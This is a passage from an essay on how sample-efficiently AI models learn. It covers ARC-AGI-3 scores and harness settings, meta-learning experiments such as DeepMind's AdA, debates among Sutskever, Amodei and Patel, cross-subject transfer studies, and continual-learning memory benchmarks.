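Most of the other models in that table are still far behind. Grok 4.7 scored 10.05% in September, a small DeepSeek model scored 5.81% in October, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% in November. Inkling 2 Small had scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the test, in which a model sees a few worked examples of a visual puzzle and has to solve another. So a model can be good at inferring a rule from examples chosen for it but poor at discovering rules by acting.

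The December announcement also gave the results of the offline competition, which used the other hidden set. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. The press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* reports that 4,923 teams competed, and that the runner-up finished 1.40 points behind the winner and the third-placed team, from NVIDIA, another 11.86 points behind the runner-up.

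These entries have to run without internet access, which rules out the leading commercial models. Tufa Labs won an earlier round, in June, using an open model with 27 billion parameters that wrote and ran Python code as it played, so a system built around a fairly small model can do well. However, the competitors designed their systems for these games, whereas ARC Prize's main leaderboard is for general-purpose models that, as far as ARC Prize can tell, have had no special preparation.

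### Why does the harness matter so much?

GPT-6 Astra's two scores differ by 37 points, although its weights were the same in both tests. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already identified the main cause in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored surprisingly low.

One problem was that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the guesses and plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game again on the next move.

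The harness also discarded the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. One picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record could hold only about 42 pictures. The sixth level of the public game vc33 takes about 50 moves, so the start of the level could be gone from the record before a model finished it.

OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's reasoning and, instead of deleting old messages, used compaction, in which the model summarizes a long record and continues from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

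This makes the gap between people and models in July look much smaller. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was 7.8%, but with a working memory it scored within ten points of the average human tester on the public games. However, the public games are easier than the hidden ones and had been available for more than three months when OpenAI released the model, so its 38.3% on them isn't comparable with Opus 5's 30.2% on the hidden games.

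ARC Prize's tests of Astra suggest that a model can partly make up for lost memory by reasoning longer. With the standard harness, raising the reasoning effort from medium to the maximum increased Astra's score from 38.6% to 62.7%. When Astra kept its reasoning, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium upwards.

The content of that reasoning helps explain the difference. Astra wrote down the mechanics of a game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the board and planning moves. A player who has such rules can test a plan without making a move. The EMPA program did something similar, but its designers gave it a language for describing games, whereas Astra made up its own. If the harness deletes the rules after each move, the model has to keep rediscovering them.

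ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of elaborate harnesses. Before the launch, it asked researchers to build general harnesses after seeing only three public games, then tested them on the other games. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but the model scored 0% on bp35 with or without it. The harness apparently contained a strategy that suited some games and not others, so part of the credit for the higher score belonged to the people who wrote it.

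Keeping a model's own reasoning, by contrast, gives the model no information about any particular game. Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, told The Decoder that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but that this is acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported. The standard harness is still useful for comparing companies' models on equal terms, but the scores with reasoning kept are more informative for comparing models with people, because people remember their plans from one move to the next.

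### Fewer moves, but at what cost?

The move count includes both the moves a player makes to find out how a game works and those needed to carry out a plan once the rules are clear. A player who learns at an ordinary speed but plans very well will score highly, so Astra's advantage in moves doesn't necessarily mean that it learned from half as much experience.

The human players also had little reason to limit their moves. ARC Prize paid them about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved, however many moves it took. Each game had a soft limit of 20 minutes, and a typical attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. Under those conditions, it made sense to press a key and see what happened rather than spend time thinking. The models weren't told how the test was scored either, but they had been trained to reason at length before acting.

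People might need far fewer moves if each one cost them money, but nobody seems to have tested this on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize estimates the fewest moves that someone who already understands each game would need. The official score uses only a player's total moves, but subtracting this estimate from that total would roughly measure how many moves the player spent on learning.

Move counts also leave out the computation used to choose each move. Longer thinking on each move made Astra cheaper to run, because it needed fewer moves and the harness called the model less often. With the standard harness, a run cost $48,090 at medium effort and $26,098 at maximum effort.

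Whether to count this computation depends on the purpose of the comparison. An hour of computation is worthwhile if it avoids a wasted laboratory experiment that would take a week, but not if it only saves a few moves in a computer game, where moves take almost no time.

The score also doesn't account for what a player learned beforehand. The hidden games rule out memorized solutions, but nobody outside the companies knows how much the models were trained on similar games. Human players have experience of games too, and ARC Prize didn't try to find people who had never played any.

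The 115% limit matters less, but it hides how far the best models exceed the human baseline. Without it, a model that used half as many moves as the baseline would score 400% on a level. A model can also make up for a slow level with a fast one in the same game, which is how Astra could score 99.9% while beating the median person on only 96% of levels. Two models can therefore both score close to 100% even if one needs far fewer moves than the other.

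### Do other games give the same answer?

Other tests with human players give a less flattering picture of the models, though they measure different things and mostly used older models.

In the *Reason to Play* experiments, the reasoning models reached a first win in about as many moves as people but won fewer levels. ARC-AGI-3 gives an unfinished level a score of zero, so with the same performance there, the models would have scored well below people.

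The AI GameStore, which Lance Ying and colleagues introduced in early 2026, uses games that look more like the ones people play for fun. Its first version had 100 games adapted from popular titles on Apple's App Store and the games shop Steam. Seven leading models that could process images played short sessions, and even the best scored less than 10% of the human average on most games. The models had particular trouble with games that required memory, planning or learning how the game world worked.

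That result seems to contradict Astra's, but timing probably explains much of the disagreement. The models that did badly in the AI GameStore came out before the jump in scores on ARC-AGI-3, when leading models failed at those games too. The tests also differ in ways that would matter for newer models. Players in the AI GameStore earn points within a short session, so extra moves aren't penalized as they are in ARC-AGI-3. Its games also resemble commercial ones, so people can use the kind of background knowledge that made them 11 times faster in the experiment by Dubey and colleagues.

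*Learn2Play Bench* has agents repeatedly play games whose rules defy common sense. A model that relies on what it already knows will start with wrong expectations and can recover only by learning from its failures. ARC-AGI-3 avoids familiar symbols, so it rarely creates such expectations. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show how readily a model abandons wrong expectations, or how well it applies what it learned in one attempt to the next.

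Results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, are a more direct reason for caution. Witness's creator, Guanghan Ning, gave Opus 5 a score of 43.4, statistically level with the earlier models Kimi K3 and Fable 5. Opus 5 also improved much less over Opus 4.8 than its ARC-AGI-3 score would suggest. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move. But it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined its rules in a less familiar way.

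As Ning points out, the pattern fits a model that has practised on similar games, though Witness can't show what Anthropic trained the model on. The results also come from Opus 5, which scored less than a third as high as Astra later did on ARC-AGI-3. Testing the newer models on Witness would help show how much of their improvement on ARC-AGI-3 carries over to other games.

### Which kind of efficiency is this?

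ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently players use actions. When their reasoning is retained, the best models now match or beat the action efficiency of the typical successful human player, at least in small games that have fixed rules and wait for the player to move. This shows that a model with fixed weights can work out an unfamiliar system from a small amount of experience.

The results don't show that training a model from scratch takes less data, because Astra had finished its training before it played its first game.

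Results on unfamiliar games are relevant to how much data it takes to add one skill to a trained model, but only for some skills. Most people who solve an ARC-AGI-3 game do so within minutes. The game responds immediately to every move, and its rules are simple enough for a model to write down. A lawyer learning to draft securities filings may wait weeks to find out about a mistake, and much of what makes a filing good is hard to state as a rule. Developers still buy large numbers of expert examples for work like that, and we can't tell from a model's speed at learning puzzle games how many of those examples it could do without.

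## Can training on the right benchmarks produce a general ability to learn?

Developers can't write a practice task for everything that people might ask of a model. But a model that practises on enough different tasks may pick up a general way of learning new ones, which would make the missing tasks matter much less. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. The possibility of meta-learning is the best argument that developers can reach human-level sample efficiency with the current approach just by adding more and better practice.

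### How practice can teach a program to learn

Imagine a game with ten closed boxes, one of which holds a prize. The player gets six tries, opening one box each time, and the prize stays where it is. Then a new game starts with the prize in another box, chosen at random. A program that can't remember its earlier tries wins 0.6 times per game on average. A program with a memory can skip the boxes it has found empty and, once it finds the prize, keep going back to it. Its chance of winning on try $i$ is $i/10$, so its average number of wins per game is

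$$\frac{1+2+3+4+5+6}{10} = 2.1$$

Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns more reward, so over many games it will push the program towards searching systematically and remembering the results, even though nobody programmed it to do either.

If the prize were always in the third box, the program would learn to open the third box and win every time without learning to search. Varying the prize's location matters because it makes a memorized answer useless.

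In general, training looks for the weights $w$ that maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{m}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i(m, w, h_{i-1})\right]$$

where $m$ is a task drawn from a large pool, $k$ is the number of attempts at it, $R_i$ is the reward on attempt $i$, and $h_{i-1}$ is the memory of the attempts before. The same weights have to serve for every task. If the pool is large enough, they can hold only what helps across many tasks, and anything specific to one task has to go through the memory.

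DeepMind tried this on a large scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). The company trained AdA, a transformer-based agent that received a first-person view of a simulated three-dimensional world as pixels. Each task had its own rules. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. Some rules were hidden, so AdA had to discover them by experimenting.

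During training, AdA had up to six attempts at each task, and each attempt lasted 10 to 40 seconds. It kept its memory between attempts and lost it before the next task. The main version trained on tasks drawn from a pool of 25 billion for 100 billion steps, or at least a century of continuous play.

The researchers then froze AdA's weights and gave it 30 new hand-designed tasks, which people also played. Both got better with practice, and AdA improved at least as steeply as the people did, especially over the first few attempts. It typically tried combinations of objects until one worked, then repeated the solution more quickly. The comparison may slightly favor AdA, because the human players complained of lag.

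AdA scored higher when it trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks than on one of 200 million, and the larger of two networks gained more from the bigger pool. AdA also learned much better when the training program picked tasks at the edge of its ability rather than at random.

But AdA failed one of the hand-made tasks, which required using one object as a tool to move another, while people managed it. Such tool use was extremely rare in AdA's training world. AdA had learned how to learn the kinds of thing its training contained, and even billions of tasks built from one set of components can leave out something a child would work out.

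Meta-learning also requires extensive training before an agent can learn new tasks quickly. According to *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023), an agent needs thousands of different tasks before it can generalize, and a single training run of AdA took five weeks. AdA was about as sample-efficient as a person if we count only its experience with a new task, but far less so if we also count all its earlier training.

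Language models seem to have acquired something similar without being designed to. The essayist Gwern argues that text from across the internet contains so many different hard problems that training on predicting it was enough to produce meta-learning in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

### A GPT-3 moment for reinforcement learning

Before GPT-3, developers usually fine-tuned a pre-trained model separately for each task. GPT-3 was trained on enough text that a few examples in its prompt were often sufficient. In June 2025, the founders of Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, predicted a similar change for reinforcement learning in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They expected developers to move from a small number of environments to thousands of varied ones, which would let models adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

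They also estimated how much practice this would take. By their estimate, DeepSeek-R1 had trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person six years of non-stop work at five minutes each. A reinforcement learning run that used as much computation as leading developers then spent on pre-training would be 1,000 times larger, and so would need about 6,000 years of tasks. They rounded this to 10,000 years, about the amount of work that went into *Grand Theft Auto V* or Windows Server 2008.

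The estimate is rough. The DeepSeek run described earlier used only about 208,000 questions, which would reduce the estimate from 6,000 years to 2,000. But these figures count each task once, no matter how many times the model attempts it.

Nobody could write that many tasks by hand, so Barnett and colleagues proposed "replication training". The model gets a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write a program that behaves identically, which a computer can check. They doubted this would be enough to automate all work, because a model that can reproduce software from a specification may still be poor at managing a project or deciding what to build.

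Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made a broader version of the argument to Patel in February 2026. Early language models trained on narrow collections of text generalized poorly, and they improved when developers trained them on text from across the internet. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is repeating this history, starting with competition mathematics, then adding code, and now expanding to many other tasks. On this view, a developer builds a spreadsheet environment mainly to add to the variety of tasks that helps a model generalize, just as GPT-2's developers included web pages for breadth rather than to teach the model any particular page.

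Amodei admits it is a puzzle that models need trillions of tokens when people don't. He suggests that pre-training falls somewhere between a person's education and evolution, because a model starts from random weights and a baby doesn't. Learning from the prompt falls somewhere between what a person picks up in a few minutes and what they learn over months. According to the summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, his position is that the puzzle is interesting but probably doesn't matter.

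The analogy between pre-training and evolution explains why training on trillions of tokens needn't count against the current approach, but it doesn't show that the approach works. If pre-training does for a model some of what evolution did for people, a trained model should need about as little data as a person to learn its next skill. That prediction is testable, and the evidence is mixed.

The best evidence that it can is GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games. The leading models usually either misunderstood a game or understood it and played about as efficiently as a person. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected models to need many more moves than people even once they could finish the games. When ARC Prize let Astra write code as it played, Astra built a set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, added one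 for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols, and wrote a script to check its predictions against what it saw. That looks like a general procedure for learning games, and it is roughly what Barnett and colleagues had forecast. But OpenAI hasn't published how many environments Astra practised in or how similar they were, so it's hard to tell how widely the procedure applies.

### Sutskever's two students

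Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, made the best-known argument on the other side. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this a very fundamental problem.

Sutskever compares two students who take up competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every problem available, memorizes the proof techniques and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. Models resemble the first student but with even more practice, because developers collect every competition problem ever set and then generate variations on them. The second student is also the more intelligent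 by Chollet's definition, which divides skill by the experience used to acquire it.

Sutskever used this to explain why models did so well on difficult tests yet made strange mistakes at work. A model asked to fix a bug might introduce a new one and, when told about that, bring back the original. Developers have to choose what to include in reinforcement learning, whereas early pre-training used all the text they could get. They want their next model to look good at launch, so they take ideas for environments from the published tests. Patel said this makes the researchers the real reward hackers. If models also generalize poorly, they get high scores without matching ability elsewhere.

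Sutskever accepts that evolution prepared people to generalize well in seeing and moving, which animals have needed to do for hundreds of millions of years. But our ancestors didn't need algebra or Python. If people also learn those quickly and reliably, the explanation is more likely to be a better way of learning than inherited knowledge.

This is a good argument against the idea that evolution gave people specific knowledge of each field, but a weaker one against the idea that people inherit broader assumptions. Programming relies on language, planning and an understanding of cause and effect, all of which are much older than computers. A student who does well after 100 hours has also had a decade or more of school. Most students wouldn't do that well, so the example compares models with somebody who has what Sutskever calls the "it" factor.

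Later events also weigh against the analogy. Faisal reports that in December 2026 ARC Prize's organizers pointed to an AI proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. A model that was only an over-trained competitor should have stalled on this research, because old competition problems don't contain the answers. Within mathematics, at least, skill has carried over from exercises to research.

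It has carried over much less to other kinds of work. Patel said in November 2026 that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor." A person who could solve those problems would presumably learn video editing in a few months. So Sutskever still seems right about how little training in one field helps in another, though he underestimated how much it could achieve within a single field.

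### Why buy an environment for every skill?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) noted that AI developers were paying for environments that taught models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel, whereas people don't rehearse every piece of software they might one day need. Patel argued that if models will soon learn such things on the job, this work is pointless, and if they won't, human-level AI isn't close.

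Patel also quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the practice to the expert systems of the 1980s. Companies then paid specialists to help turn their knowledge into rules, and now they pay specialists for thousands of worked examples that a model is trained to imitate. Millidge takes the need for so much effort as a sign that the models lack the core of learning.

The essay's most concrete example is a dinner conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist described spending time looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thinks the reply misses the point, because this laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and next week the biologist will have another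 small task just as specific to the lab. An employer doesn't have to build a training pipeline for each task, because the biologist can learn it when a colleague explains what to look for.

Some defenders of the spending say it is cheaper to teach a skill once, during training, than to have every copy of a model learn it separately for every customer. Patel agrees about browsers and terminals. But a large part of most jobs is specific to one company and can't be taught in the training run.

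The dilemma leaves out a third possibility, though, which Amodei and Barnett and colleagues are betting on. Training in purpose-built environments may be how a model becomes able to learn on the job. AdA needed a vast number of prepared tasks before it could handle new ones, and an observer could not have judged from the preparation whether the plan would succeed. Companies also have customers to satisfy, so they would want a model that can use Excel this year even if they expected a better learner in 2028.

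Patel's argument suggests a way to test whether practice is adding up to a general ability to learn. If it is, each new skill should take fewer examples and attempts than a similar earlier one, rather than the hundredth skill taking about as many as the tenth. Companies must have these figures but don't publish them. Total spending on expert data is a poor substitute, because it could rise in either case as developers take on harder work.

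### How far does practice in one subject help with another?

Researchers outside the large companies have tested a smaller version of the question by training a model on one subject and measuring its performance on others.

Some models trained on puzzles or games have also improved at mathematics. In Logic-RL, a 2025 experiment, Tian Xie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,000 puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Its score on the AIME mathematics competition rose by 125% from its starting level, and its score on an easier competition rose by 38%. In SPIRAL, Bo Liu and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter model play a three-card version of poker against itself. Its results improved by 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on general reasoning tests, although its training included neither kind of problem. The researchers traced this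 to habits that help in both poker and the tests, such as working through cases one by one and calculating expected values.

However, these models belong to the Qwen family, and as described earlier, a Qwen model can improve at mathematics even when it trains with random rewards. Poker may therefore have helped mainly by getting the model to use what it already knew. The habits are useful, but a model that has learned to work through cases in poker and applies this to algebra hasn't necessarily become quicker at learning algebra.

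Another 2025 study fits this reading. It introduced Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems with checkable answers in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. Models improved easily at mathematics, code and science when trained on other subjects, but improved meaningfully at logic, simulation and tables only when trained on them directly. This seems to be because pre-training text contains much more mathematics, code and science, which gave the models existing knowledge to draw on when they trained on other subjects.

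The type of training also matters. Maggie Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 reasoning models in 2025 and found that most of those that had become good at mathematics hadn't improved much at other things. They then trained one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics in two ways. Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts carried over well to other subjects, whereas training it to imitate written solutions often made it worse at them. This is some evidence for using environments rather than the worked examples that worry Millidge.

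The gains can extend to tasks that a model could barely do before, as Cheng and colleagues found with BoxNet, but they tend to be small on such tasks.

All of these experiments used small models and one or a few subjects, so they can't rule out what Amodei expects from training on a very wide range. Early language models trained on narrow text would have looked unpromising too. The experiments also compared scores before and after training, which doesn't directly show how quickly a model learns a new subject. A more useful experiment would train one of two copies of a model on 50 subjects, then count how many attempts each copy needs to reach the same standard in a 51st.

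### What happens when developers train for the test?

A benchmark stops measuring how well a model learns new tasks if developers train on similar tasks. This happens even without cheating if the format is public and a good score is worth having.

Claude Opus 5 may be an example. It was the first Anthropic model developed after ARC-AGI-3's format became public, and its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far larger on ARC-AGI-3 than on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games. The Decoder suggests that training could have produced this pattern if annotators labelled useful moves, mistakes and recoveries in similar puzzles, and reinforcement learning rewarded exploring and working out rules. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain.

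Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, thinks Witness doesn't settle the question. Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8 on one Witness game with unusual rules, but that could be a fluke, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring much lower overall. The Witness game on which Opus 5 did best had familiar rules, so it wasn't much of a test of novelty.

Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness overall, but by much less. He compares this to the history of coding tests. Models first mastered HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, then competition problems that change regularly, and now they work as coding agents on whole projects. Each target got most of the training effort for a while, and the models' range grew as researchers added harder and more unusual cases.

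If Ning is right, training a model for particular tests can also make it more general, because its abilities spread outwards from whatever developers are currently targeting. The current approach would then work better in fields where people keep inventing new tests than on a narrow task such as interpreting the slides in one biologist's laboratory.

The same issue arises with harnesses, and it is easier to see there because people can read the code. The Duke University harness described earlier helped Opus 4.6 greatly on one game and not at all on another. In The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Chollet argues that being general means being able to face any new task and work it out alone, not having been trained for a long list of tasks. If ordinary people can do that without a specially written guide, he argues, a generally intelligent machine shouldn't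 need one.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes Schema, a later harness that did much better. Schema has a model write the rules of a game as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, it scored 98.98% across the 25 public games. This slightly overstates how well Schema works, because the researchers reran any game that scored below 80 with the stronger model and kept the better result, and because the public games are the easier ones. Still, Schema used the same method for all 25 games. The Duke harness apparently gave the model a strategy, whereas Schema gave it a procedure for finding out how a game works, which is useful in any game whose rules can be written down.

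A strategy learned in training can slow a model's learning when the model applies it in the wrong place. ARC Prize studied 160 games played in the spring of 2026 by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which both scored under 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the models kept mistaking new games for old ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 decided that one game, which was about combinations of keys, might be Breakout, with a paddle and a ball, and it never recovered from the mistake.

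A system can also score well without being anything like a general learner. On ARC-AGI-2, the earlier test with static puzzles, the winning competition score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million parameters, smaller than the smallest GPT-2 and trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program that scored 13.33% on the public puzzles with no neural network, only a search guided by hand-written assumptions about shapes and objects. Chollet designed these puzzles to measure how efficiently a system learns, but people still found ways to build in much of what the system would otherwise have had to learn.

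### What would the right benchmark measure?

Patel thinks good measures of general progress already exist, and lists four in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*: how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how fast it masters a new video game, how many open mathematical problems it can solve, and how quickly a model that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity.

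The list was partly an answer to Cindy Wu, who had objected that Patel was skipping the hard part, which is defining a metric that a model can't raise by cheating and supplying the data and environments that make the definition work. All of this has to happen before anyone can improve the metric. Wu thinks most of the work of building human-level AI is turning vague goals into things that a program can score.

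Patel replied that a better learning method improves results on many tasks at once. Google's researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images. Developers first got reasoning models working on school mathematics and simple code, and the same technique now helps in many other fields. So a few dissimilar measures are enough to judge a learning method without defining intelligence, because a trick that inflates the score on one is unlikely to raise them all.

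Patel and Wu are partly talking about different uses of a benchmark. Patel's reply works well for researchers comparing two learning methods, who can do so with a handful of measures. But a developer who wants a model to edit videos needs a reward for good editing, and improvement on other measures won't provide one. If a general learning method exists and those measures lead researchers to it, Wu's problem becomes smaller, because the model could learn editing from a person's comments. Until then, somebody has to do what Wu describes for each skill separately.

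Some of Patel's measures also reveal more about sample efficiency than others. Prediction loss is the easiest to compute, and thezvi notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has now proposed it as a way for outsiders to follow progress. But a developer can lower the loss by adding data, so it measures sample efficiency only if everyone has the same limit on how much text they can use, as in the BabyLM competition.

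Learning new games is a closer test of a general ability to learn. Patel described it in November 2026 as one of the main remaining differences between people and models, but on ARC-AGI-3's small turn-based games that difference had disappeared by September. ARC-AGI-3's total number of moves doesn't separate practice on similar games from learning during the test. Test designers could separate them by reporting results as in AdA, with one score for the first attempt and others for later ones. A model that has practised on similar games will score high throughout, while one that is learning during the test will start lower and improve.

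### Could a model rediscover physics from old books?

A big advantage of the test with a corpus ending in 1700 is that developers can't train for it by accident. The answer isn't in the data, as long as they keep out modern introductions and footnotes.

As stated, though, the test is too hard to be informative, because no person could have passed it. Newton published his theory of gravity in 1687, and it agreed with nearly everything astronomers could then measure. The mathematics of curved space, the theory of electromagnetism and the discovery that Mercury's orbit differed slightly from Newton's prediction all came in the 19th century. Even with all three, physicists did not arrive at general relativity until 1915. Demis Hassabis has suggested a fairer version, with a corpus that ends in 1911.

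Another problem is that too little text survives. The main collection of transcribed English books from before 1700 has on the order of a billion words. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with less than 100 million parameters. Adding text in Latin and other languages would help, but the model would still be tiny. Learning from a prompt also seems to need at least 2.5 billion tokens of pre-training, as noted earlier. The test is right to demand a learner far more sample-efficient than today's, but if a model failed, we couldn't tell whether it lacked imagination or just hadn't learned the language well enough.

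Later cut-off dates leave more text to train on, and researchers have begun to use it. A team at the universities of Zurich and Cologne built Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models trained on 80 billion tokens of historical text. The training text for the earliest version ends in 1913. The team built the models mainly so that historians could question a model that wasn't trained on anything about later events.

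An experiment with talkie, a 2026 model, comes closer to testing learning. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They then put a few short programs in its prompt and asked it to write others. The programs were in Python, which appeared 60 years after talkie's training text ends. The model wrote some very simple programs correctly, most of them a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case it replaced a plus sign with a minus sign to turn a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it. It did far worse than a similar model trained on the modern web.

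This result is small, but it isn't subject to the same doubt as those for Opus 5 and Astra, since talkie can't have practised on anything like it. It shows some ability to pick up an entirely foreign skill from a few examples, and how much of a modern model's apparent quickness with code comes from having seen code before. A person who had read only books from before 1931 could learn much more Python from a short manual than talkie did. Nobody has yet trained a historical model at the scale of a leading one, and there may not be enough old text to do it.

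ARC Prize never regarded a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of human-level AI, because the benchmark's games are small and have fixed rules and goals. Faisal reports that its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, is planned for the first quarter of 2027 and will target what the organizers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones. ARC Prize has also said it is considering how to test whether AI systems can improve themselves.

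Invention and sample efficiency are different abilities. A system might invent a great deal by trying millions of possibilities, and a quick learner might never have an original idea. Invention is also harder to score than a puzzle with a known solution, so Wu's objection applies here too. If ARC-AGI-4 rewards new ideas without counting the attempts behind them, it could be an excellent benchmark without measuring how much experience a model needs to learn an ordinary job.

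## Can models retain what they learn on the job?

Patel gave video editing as an example of a job that GPT-6 still can't do. A human editor gets a lot wrong on the first project for a new client, such as starting the music too early, rushing the jokes and using the old logo. By the fiftieth project, the editor has learned the client's taste and so gets few corrections.

The job also requires retaining what was learned from one project to the next. A model might work out the client's taste during the first project as fast as a person would, but unless somebody saves a record, it starts the second with no information about the client. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) compare this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but can't form new ones.

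Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without losing earlier skills. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark described below, gives a general formula for one step of it. With the weights written as $w$, it is

$$(w_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U(w_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here $s$ is everything the system has saved outside the weights, $e$ is the new experience, and $U$ is the procedure that turns experience into lasting changes. If the developer freezes the weights, only $s$ can change.

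### Where could fifty projects go?

The simplest option is to keep the whole record in the model's context, meaning its current input. If each project produces 200,000 tokens of transcripts, client comments and tool output, fifty projects produce 10 million tokens. A one-million-token context can hold only the last five projects.

A bigger context would fit them all, but at a price. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a record of $n$ tokens takes about $n^2/2$ comparisons. Fifty projects in one context therefore take

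$$\frac{(50n)^2/2}{50 \times n^2/2} = 50$$

times as many comparisons as fifty projects handled separately. The context also stores the evidence rather than the lesson, so the model has to work out the client's taste again each time it reads the record.

Written notes are much shorter, and the client can read and correct them. They may also remain useful after a change of model. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests this by giving different models memories built up from ordinary feedback. But notes leave out whatever the model overlooked or couldn't put into words. For example, a note to "give the jokes more room" doesn't specify how many frames to leave.

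Notes from one task can also mislead an agent on another. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that learns a repair rule from one kind of bug and later finds the rule in its prompt when fixing another kind. Similarly, an editing agent might learn from ten sports videos that the client likes quick cuts, then use them in a memorial film.

Another option is compaction, the summarizing that OpenAI used for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. If the model summarizes its earlier summary each time, the losses compound. If each round has a 95% chance of keeping a given detail, a detail from the first project has about an 8% chance of surviving the next 49 rounds.

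Finally, a developer can train the experience into the weights. This takes up no room in the prompt, and weights can hold skills that nobody can describe. But each client would need a separate version of the model, unless clients agreed to share what it learned from them. At one byte per parameter, a full copy of a five-trillion-parameter model is five terabytes. A developer that tests a model for safety before release would also have to decide how often to retest one that keeps changing. The best-known difficulty is that new training can destroy old skills.

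### How well do context and notes work?

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested memory on sequences of related tasks in six fields, including software engineering and sales forecasting. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing conventions, such as listing some prices in cents and others in dollars. An agent that remembers the conventions can answer later questions with fewer queries. Halfway through, the tables are renamed and some columns change format, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

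A strong model may do well on such tasks without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran each system with and without its memory of earlier tasks and calculated

$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{with}} - r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\text{max}} - r_{\text{without}}}$$

where $r$ is the average reward and $r_{\text{max}}$ is the highest possible. A system that scores 20 out of 100 without memory and 40 with it has a gain of 25%.

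| Where the system kept its experience | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, with automatic compaction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notepad the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Mem0, which retrieves the ten most relevant memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full record in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
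| Codex, with automatic compaction | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE, a playbook updated after each task | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full record works better than systems built to manage memory. It did beat the notepads and ACE, but Mem0 matched it with GPT-5.4, and Claude Code came within the margin of error with Sonnet 4.6. The sequences were also only tens of tasks long, which favours keeping the full record, so the results are weak evidence about how well this would work with a record of 10 million tokens.

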